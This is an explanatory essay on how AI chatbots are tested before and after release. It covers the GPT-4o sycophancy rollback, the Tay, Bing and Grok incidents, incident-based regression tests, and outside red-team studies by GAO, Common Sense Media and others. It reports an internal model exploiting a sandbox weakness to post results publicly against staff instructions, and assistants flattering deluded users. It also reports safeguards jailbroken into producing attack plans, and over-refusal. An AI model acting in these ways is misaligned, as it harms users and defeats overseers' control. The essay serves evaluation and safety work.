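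Engineers should choose their measures before a test begins. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests of a programming assistant in which each change has a stated target, and guardrail metrics show whether anything else got worse. The engineers do not adjust their statistics for the number of measures, so their results call for caution. A team that checks 20 independent measures at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of seeing at least one apparent difference between two identical versions. The Copilot engineers weigh each result against its target, all the guardrails and qualitative testing rather than relying on one favourable number.

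A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault that the tests missed. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a canary release, in which the new version receives a small share of live traffic, for instance 10%. The release software moves everyone to the new version if its measurements stay acceptable for a set period, and restores the old version if they get worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria in advance, which makes it harder for a team that wants to launch to explain away a bad result.

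Some staged releases do not assign users at random. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* reports that before OpenAI merged ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, it gave the merged version to a few Pro subscribers, and some complained that the assistant had lost its personality. Such complaints can reveal a fault, but paying enthusiasts may want different things from free users.

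### Why an A/B test misses rare failures

Suppose engineers compare 100,000 replies from the old version with 100,000 from the new one. The new version satisfies users slightly more often but doubles the rate of a dangerous failure.

| | Satisfying replies | Dangerous replies |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, old version | 70% | 1 in 100,000 |
| True rate, new version | 71% | 2 in 100,000 |
| Expected difference between the groups | 1,000 | 1 |
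| Typical difference due to chance | about 200 | about 1.7 |
| Replies needed in each group | 33,000 | 2.4 million |

The rise in satisfaction is about five times the typical chance difference, so the test will almost certainly detect it. The extra dangerous reply is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The new version has a 39% chance of producing no more dangerous replies than the old one during the test, and a 14% chance of producing none.

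The last row comes from a standard approximation:

replies needed in each group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates for the two versions. With the constant 7.85, the engineers have an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Replies to the same user tend to resemble each other, so a real test needs more replies.

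The invented test is a realistic size. In *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), engineers split users evenly between two versions of a property search assistant for a month and collected just over 200,000 records, enough to detect a 5.3% relative rise in clicks.

A provider with a billion replies a day could collect 2.4 million for each group within hours, but it would have to grade them. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, the false alarms would raise the number of replies needed to about 18 million per group. If the engineers missed the increase and released the new version to everyone, the assistant would give 10,000 more dangerous replies a day.

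### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented failure of this kind, the fault pleased users, so a larger test would not have helped. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

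OpenAI explained the failure twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), covers both the training and the decision to launch.

#### What changed in training

The update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further by favouring agreeable replies.

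Changes that pass testing separately can still fail when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.4 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.15 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.25 points, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05. Strong training can turn even that small lead into a consistent preference.

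#### What the checks found

| Check before release | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, preferences between replies and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
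| Hands-on expert testing | Whether the model behaves as it should | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details from more than 40 current and former employees in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Staff called the winning version HH. In the A/B test, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

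The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then the company had a specific warning as well as a vague feeling that something was wrong.

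#### The rollback

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored early use over the next two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system instructions to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had therefore released the update to all its users before it could learn anything from the weekend's monitoring. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so pausing the rollout at 5% would have limited the update to about 25 million people, probably still enough to produce loud complaints.

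According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman publicly acknowledged that more than one recent update had been too sycophantic.

### Why several kinds of evidence approved it

OpenAI's four kinds of evidence were less independent than they looked, because it had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted the same kind of rating in the A/B test. A separate measure of quality can reveal over-optimisation, but the reward and the test were both biased towards flattery.

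Return visits have a similar weakness as a measure of success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use a chatbot more, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a rise in daily use means users are benefiting.

The A/B test may also have missed part of the problem because it compared HH with the version then in use, presumably GG. If GG already flattered people, the test could at most show how much worse HH was.

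Short tests can also miss effects that develop slowly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat models designed to be engaging, reports an A/B test for every model update, with results assessed over one week. A week of results can show whether people enjoy a friendlier assistant, but not whether they come to depend on it over several months.

The safety evaluations mostly dealt with malicious users, but sycophancy also affects people who mean no harm and enjoy praise. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's published rules discouraged the behaviour.

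Expert testing exists to catch problems that the scores miss, and delaying the update for a week would have had little downside. OpenAI's managers still had a reasonable argument for launching, because the A/B test reflected the choices of many real users, while the objections came from a few employees who could not point to a bad score. This one case doesn't show how often expert testers object to harmless updates.

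#### New release rules

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating faults such as deception, hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts), unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch. It said indirect measurements or expert judgement could justify a block even when A/B test results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

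Later releases show how the promise about limitations worked in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for example, is a safety document for a routine change to ChatGPT's models. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated the free version to be briefer and less flattering, and disclosed that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of the company's measures. Its score on an OpenAI mental health test also fell, from 51.7 to 48.7. However, Infobae relays a complaint that OpenAI published no comparative results on flattery, so readers could not tell how well the change had reduced it.

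### Tay, Bing and Grok

Three other chatbots failed in public for different reasons.

| | Tay, March 2016 | Bing chat, February 2023 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A coordinated attack by users | Long conversations confused the model, and it copied users' tone | A code change reactivated old instructions |
| Time to detection | Within 24 hours | Within the first week of a limited preview | By the next morning |
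| Repair | Microsoft took it offline | Microsoft limited the length of conversations | xAI disabled the bot and removed the instructions |
| Earlier test that might have caught it | A team attacking a private copy together | Hostile and emotional conversations of 15 or more turns | A rerun of fixed test posts through the whole product after every code change |

#### Tay

Before releasing Tay, a Twitter chatbot for young Americans, Microsoft added filters, ran user studies and stress-tested it. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot used by about 40 million people in China. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft says it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The company does not identify the weakness.

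Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft could learn little from XiaoIce's popularity about how a hostile group on an American network would behave. A small random trial could easily have missed the attack too, because the attackers could have waited for the full launch.

#### Bing

Microsoft introduced its Bing chatbot as a limited preview, and users gave 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. But Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* also reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recall that the chatbot made threats and told a Times columnist that it loved him.

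The 71% figure described ratings of answers, so it revealed little about what happened late in a chat. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reports that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none of these, so testers have to create them deliberately.

Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It later raised the session limit to six and let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. The limit was a quick repair that needed no retraining, but it also stopped long conversations that were going well.

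#### Grok

A code update caused Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, to fail without any change to its model. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 and restored instructions that xAI had stopped using, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions were to match the tone of the posts it answered, keep its replies engaging and not worry about offending people. The next day Grok praised Hitler and repeated the hatred in users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

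xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to particular lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to find out which ones matter. In a letter that Jewish Insider obtained, the company's head of legal affairs told lawmakers that the language model had not changed. Testing the model alone would therefore have revealed nothing. xAI said it had deleted the lines and added more testing before release. It also added a filter for hate speech before Grok posts, and thanked X's users for helping it spot problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

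xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that days earlier the company had added a public instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI did not include that instruction among the three it blamed. Czopek suggests that the bot's instructions, its training and the material it draws on probably all contributed.

New system instructions take effect without a full update, a computer programmer told Fortune (2025), so a small edit can quickly cause a serious fault. xAI had already promised in May 2025 that nobody would be able to change Grok's instructions without review, according to a lawmakers' letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper. A review limited to newly edited instructions could still miss old ones that a code change brings back.

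### Turning an incident into a permanent test

When a failure reaches users, engineers can make sure that every later version faces the same situation. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Save the conversation up to the bad reply, along with the model version, system instructions, settings and tool results.
2. Replay it many times, because a language model's replies vary. A fault that appears in 10% of runs will escape a single run 90% of the time. With 29 runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
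3. Remove parts of the input one at a time to find the cause, as xAI did.
4. Write a rule for passing and create variants with different wording, languages and conversation lengths. Include similar requests that deserve a normal answer, so that needless refusals also count as failures.
5. Check that the faulty version fails and the repaired one passes, using some variants that engineers kept out of training.
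6. Run the test after every change to the model, its instructions or the surrounding code, and decide in advance which results will block a release.

One user jokingly asked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. A test could attribute the same plan to the user, a friend and a stranger. The model would fail if it judged the plan more favourably when it was the user's. The test would also need to include some good plans, because otherwise a model that criticised everything would pass.

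The best public evidence for this approach comes from outside consumer chat. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had built tests from incidents with an internal model for long-running tasks, and that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. In one incident, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for its benchmark task said to submit them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

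OpenAI didn't report failure rates from before and after the new tests. It had also changed the model's training and added monitoring, so the report doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tests. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also warned that a replay won't always reproduce the original behaviour, which is another reason to run each case many times.

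A set of past incidents can show whether an old fault has returned, but like OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, it is a poor guide to how often a failure will occur.

### Failures that nobody reports

Published incidents are most useful for learning how a safeguard failed or which one was missing. xAI could remove instructions and observe the effect, and OpenAI could identify a missing test for sycophancy. But most of these explanations come from the companies whose products failed, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the experiments.

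No one can calculate a failure rate from the reports. The count of Tay's tweets doesn't separate out the offensive ones, and Microsoft did not publish the share of long Bing chats that went wrong. Comparing counts of known incidents across companies would also be misleading, because a company with more users or more open reporting would tend to look worse.

Public failures are also much easier to find. Strangers could read and share Tay's and Grok's posts, whereas Alexa's advice about the penny became known because the girl's mother heard it and posted it online. Even the user can miss calculator hacking, since the answer may still be right.

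Some of the first signs of ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users were emails to Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders in March 2025. The senders described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how many other users were having similar conversations but had not written in.

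## Tests by outside investigators

People outside a company can look for failures without waiting for an incident. They have no access to the provider's logs or internal detectors, so they open ordinary accounts, invent a persona for each, send messages that persona might write, and ask experts to grade the replies.

Investigators who use an ordinary account test the whole product, including its filters, memory and pop-ups, so they can find problems that a test of the model alone cannot. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews technology for families, describes a tester posing as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two replies the user preferred, as part of an A/B test.

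When a provider doesn't visibly react to an alarming message, outside investigators can't tell whether the detector missed it, an employee read and dismissed it, or the feature wasn't working yet.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for users it estimates are between 13 and 17. Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so its Youth AI Safety Institute could send the same prompts again after the launch. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half of them before the launch.

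Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. After the launch, ChatGPT offered none of these in 26% of its replies to those 201 prompts.

| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
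| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asked at least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be chance. The ten-point fall in hotlines is harder to attribute to chance. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the study can't show that the teen features caused the fall.

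Results varied widely by subject. On depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource both before and after the launch, below the institute's 95% standard. An earlier study by Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford clinicians similarly found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved in responding to explicit mentions of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions.

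ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of its 30 replies about ADHD, although the experts thought none of those prompts called for one. Needless referrals are a problem much like over-refusal, because a teenager who keeps seeing hotline numbers may stop reading them.

A reply can be good without including a referral. The clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It also refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. The institute did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed with each other, which matters much more for judging quality than for counting hotline numbers.

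#### Parental alerts

Press accounts differ on how many alerts reached parents. The Los Angeles Times wrote that parents received only a handful after conversations of up to an hour on new accounts, while TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reported that new accounts produced none. The study supports TechRadar's account.

The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and used them to play four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. They mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly from the first few exchanges, but no alert arrived.

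Four alerts came from two other accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours after the first disclosure of a crisis and the other three days after. The other two arrived after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Together, the two accounts had sent 792 prompts that called for a crisis resource, though many concerned subjects that the alerts don't cover.

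Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and then added this to its help pages. Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation.

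The study doesn't give the number of accounts on each side of the three-hour limit. Accounts linked for less time than that provide no evidence about the detector. The results from accounts linked for longer do count against OpenAI, but the older accounts had both a more alarming history and more time since linking than these did, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Alerts about eating disorders also went live only on 10 September, more than two weeks after the second round of testing began. A better test would be to link several new accounts, wait a day, and then hold one explicit conversation on each.

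For parents, the three-hour delay is itself a fault. A mother who linked the accounts because she was worried about that night could not have known that the alerts were not working yet.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't apply to the result of another test, in which testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects such as puberty and middle school. ChatGPT sometimes correctly said that the user was 13, but it never moved an account to the teen version. OpenAI has not made clear how long its age prediction should take, so a longer test might have had a different result.

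#### Money and Adam's Law

The institute gets part of its funding from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI checked a draft of the study for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the month before. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI endorsed the law. According to the study, ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements, on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance. These failures were not yet breaches, because the law takes effect in July 2027.

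Money linked to OpenAI might encourage the institute to be lenient, but it also has an interest in finding failures, because evidence that voluntary safeguards fail strengthens the case for a law that Common Sense Media wanted. Neither interest changes the counts. The counts deserve more weight than the overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk", which depends on the institute's own standards.

### The Accountability Office's covert test

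In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok while posing as people who wanted to cause harm. GAO randomly assigned two of the assistants to tests about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to tests about an attack on the electrical grid. It described the tests in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, published on 18 November 2026.

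IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). All four chatbots refused some requests at first, but the investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced usable planning information in under 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, site visits and expert interviews, and judged the plans largely viable. However, some plans contained mistakes, and the investigators did not test every instruction.

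GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which assistant produced which plan. This keeps the method from criminals but also prevents other researchers from repeating the test. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

#### What four trials can establish

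GAO accepted Anthropic's point that the trials were too few for statistical significance and could not be used to rank the assistants (MeriTalk, 2026). The trials do show that in spring 2026 a persistent person could get past the safeguards of all four products.

It is less certain whether that person gained anything. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what someone could find without an AI model. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Such a comparison could randomly assign people to use either a search engine alone or a search engine and an assistant, then have experts grade the work without knowing which tools each person had used.

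The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. GAO answered that ChatGPT had still provided information that could be used in an attack.

#### The companies' replies

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, added that it moderates accounts according to their risk, and that GAO's paid American accounts were lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, an outsider's results may apply only to the type of account used.

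OpenAI acknowledged that three responses fell short of its policies. It replayed the requests behind 325 responses with GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, which refused the prompts behind those three and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not verify this result. The replay also used requests that the investigators had written for an older model. A live attacker would have changed tactics after each refusal, and the GPT-Red experiments showed that this can make a large difference.

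The test also revealed a little about the companies' monitoring, which outsiders otherwise can't see. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether they did so for safety or by mistake. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company uses monitoring, human review and enforcement against misuse, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026). These measures can still catch an attacker who already has a complete plan, but they would have to do so before the attacker acted on it.

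### Ten assistants compared

GAO's investigators kept trying until they succeeded, whereas a test published in March 2026 by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, measured how readily assistants help users plan violent attacks. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten products, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They included clues to a violent motive, such as racist remarks, to see whether the assistants would take them into account.

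ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten assistants helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses.

This design is better than GAO's for comparing products because it gives every assistant the same kinds of attack. Like the ibuprofen question, it also tests how assistants respond to context, because earlier messages can make an innocent request alarming. The percentages therefore depend on how strictly the graders judged ordinary information given to someone whose earlier messages were suspicious.

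Claude did comparatively well here, but GAO's investigators still got planning information from it. An assistant that refuses most people can still answer someone who spends hours looking for a way around its refusals.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival companies have more expertise than most outsiders. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. A version of Claude played the user in long conversations with each model, and another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being told which model it was grading.

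GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when the system instructions encouraged them to. A direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted much better, but it also refused needlessly most often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios.

Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed to have delusions. The model usually disagreed at first and suggested professional help, then became supportive after the user ignored the advice for a few turns. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed the later encouragement.

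OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models resisted attempts to extract secrets from their instructions about as well as OpenAI's own best models, but resisted jailbreaks less well. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, which prevented many false answers but made the models less useful.

Some of OpenAI's tests replayed messages that human attackers had written against OpenAI's models. This gave Claude an advantage, because attackers targeting Claude might have found different weaknesses. Both companies warned against precise comparisons for reasons like this.

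The exercise also did not test consumer products. Each company tested the other's models through a developer interface, and both relaxed some external filters so that the tests could run. Bowman and colleagues note that many of their findings will not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters. OpenAI likewise says its results do not directly represent real-world misbehaviour.

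### Why the providers' figures look so different

The providers' own figures seem reassuring compared with these results. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 turns, while GAO succeeded with every assistant it tried. The results differ mainly because they count different things.

OpenAI's review of GAO's test found three faulty responses out of 325, a failure rate of 0.9%, while GAO counted the entire effort as one successful trial. The 0.9% rate is nearly sixty times the rate in ordinary use, but a higher rate is expected when every message comes from someone posing as an attacker. A count of faulty responses may also understate what the user ends up with, because answers that each look harmless can together form a plan.

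Suppose an assistant handles a billion messages a day, and 33 people each send it 300 requests for help with an attack. If each request has an independent 1% chance of success, about 31 of the 33 will get at least one dangerous reply. The assistant will produce about 100 such replies that day, or 0.01 per 100,000 messages. The provider could therefore be right that dangerous replies are extremely rare even if an investigator finds that nearly everyone who persists gets one.

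The teenagers' results need a different calculation because those testers weren't trying to defeat the safeguards. After the launch, when prompts about suicide and self-harm called for a crisis resource, 12% of replies offered none. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 12% of the replies to those messages omitted a needed resource, that would be 6 in every 100,000 replies overall, or 60,000 in a billion. The calculation only illustrates scale, since OpenAI's estimate is from 2025 and includes adults, and not every such message needs a new referral.

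An outside test can therefore contradict a provider's claim only when both concern the same situation. The test of new accounts is directly relevant to OpenAI's promise to alert parents, but none of these tests can show whether the figure of 15.9 per 100,000 is correct.

### What outsiders would need to see

Outside investigators see only their own conversations, however many accounts they open. To check how common a problem is, they would need a random sample of all users' conversations. They would have to draw the sample themselves, or at least verify how the provider drew it, and know how many conversations, such as temporary chats, the provider had left out. They would also need the instructions given to the provider's judge, and permission to grade the same sample with another judge and with human graders.

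With the provider's agreement, investigators could check a detector by holding scripted conversations on ordinary accounts without telling the employees who review flags. Afterwards, the provider would disclose whether and when its software flagged each conversation and what the reviewers decided. This would measure recall on the scripted cases, and it could have settled the dispute over parental alerts.

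Common Sense Media asks OpenAI for access to products before and after release, data sets for building better tests, and the results of the company's internal assessments. Access before release would produce findings sooner. Common Sense Media had not been able to test ChatGPT for Teens when OpenAI announced it, so its results appeared after teenagers had begun using the product. But testing before release can't show how common a problem is among users, because nobody is using the product yet.

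The privacy argument against sharing conversations is strong. People tell assistants about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and removing names may not hide who they are. A message about the only pharmacist in a small town can identify her without naming her. Users who let a company improve its models with their chats may not have agreed to let strangers read them, and some of those users are children. The risk is greatest for rare failures because unusual conversations are easier to trace to one person, which is also why Clio drops very small groups.

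Companies also have security reasons to withhold logs and details of their detectors. The logs contain successful attacks and the dangerous answers they produced, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. Details of the detectors would help people avoid them. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to publish what triggers a parental alert, which would help parents understand the feature but would also help teenagers avoid triggering it.

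These are good reasons not to publish the logs, but weaker reasons to refuse access to a few vetted researchers. Investigators could run their own judge on the provider's computers and take away only totals, with small numbers withheld or rounded. They would still have to read some flagged conversations to find out how often the judge was wrong, so users would lose some privacy. The public WildChat conversations avoid the problem of consent, but they are too old to show how common failures are now.
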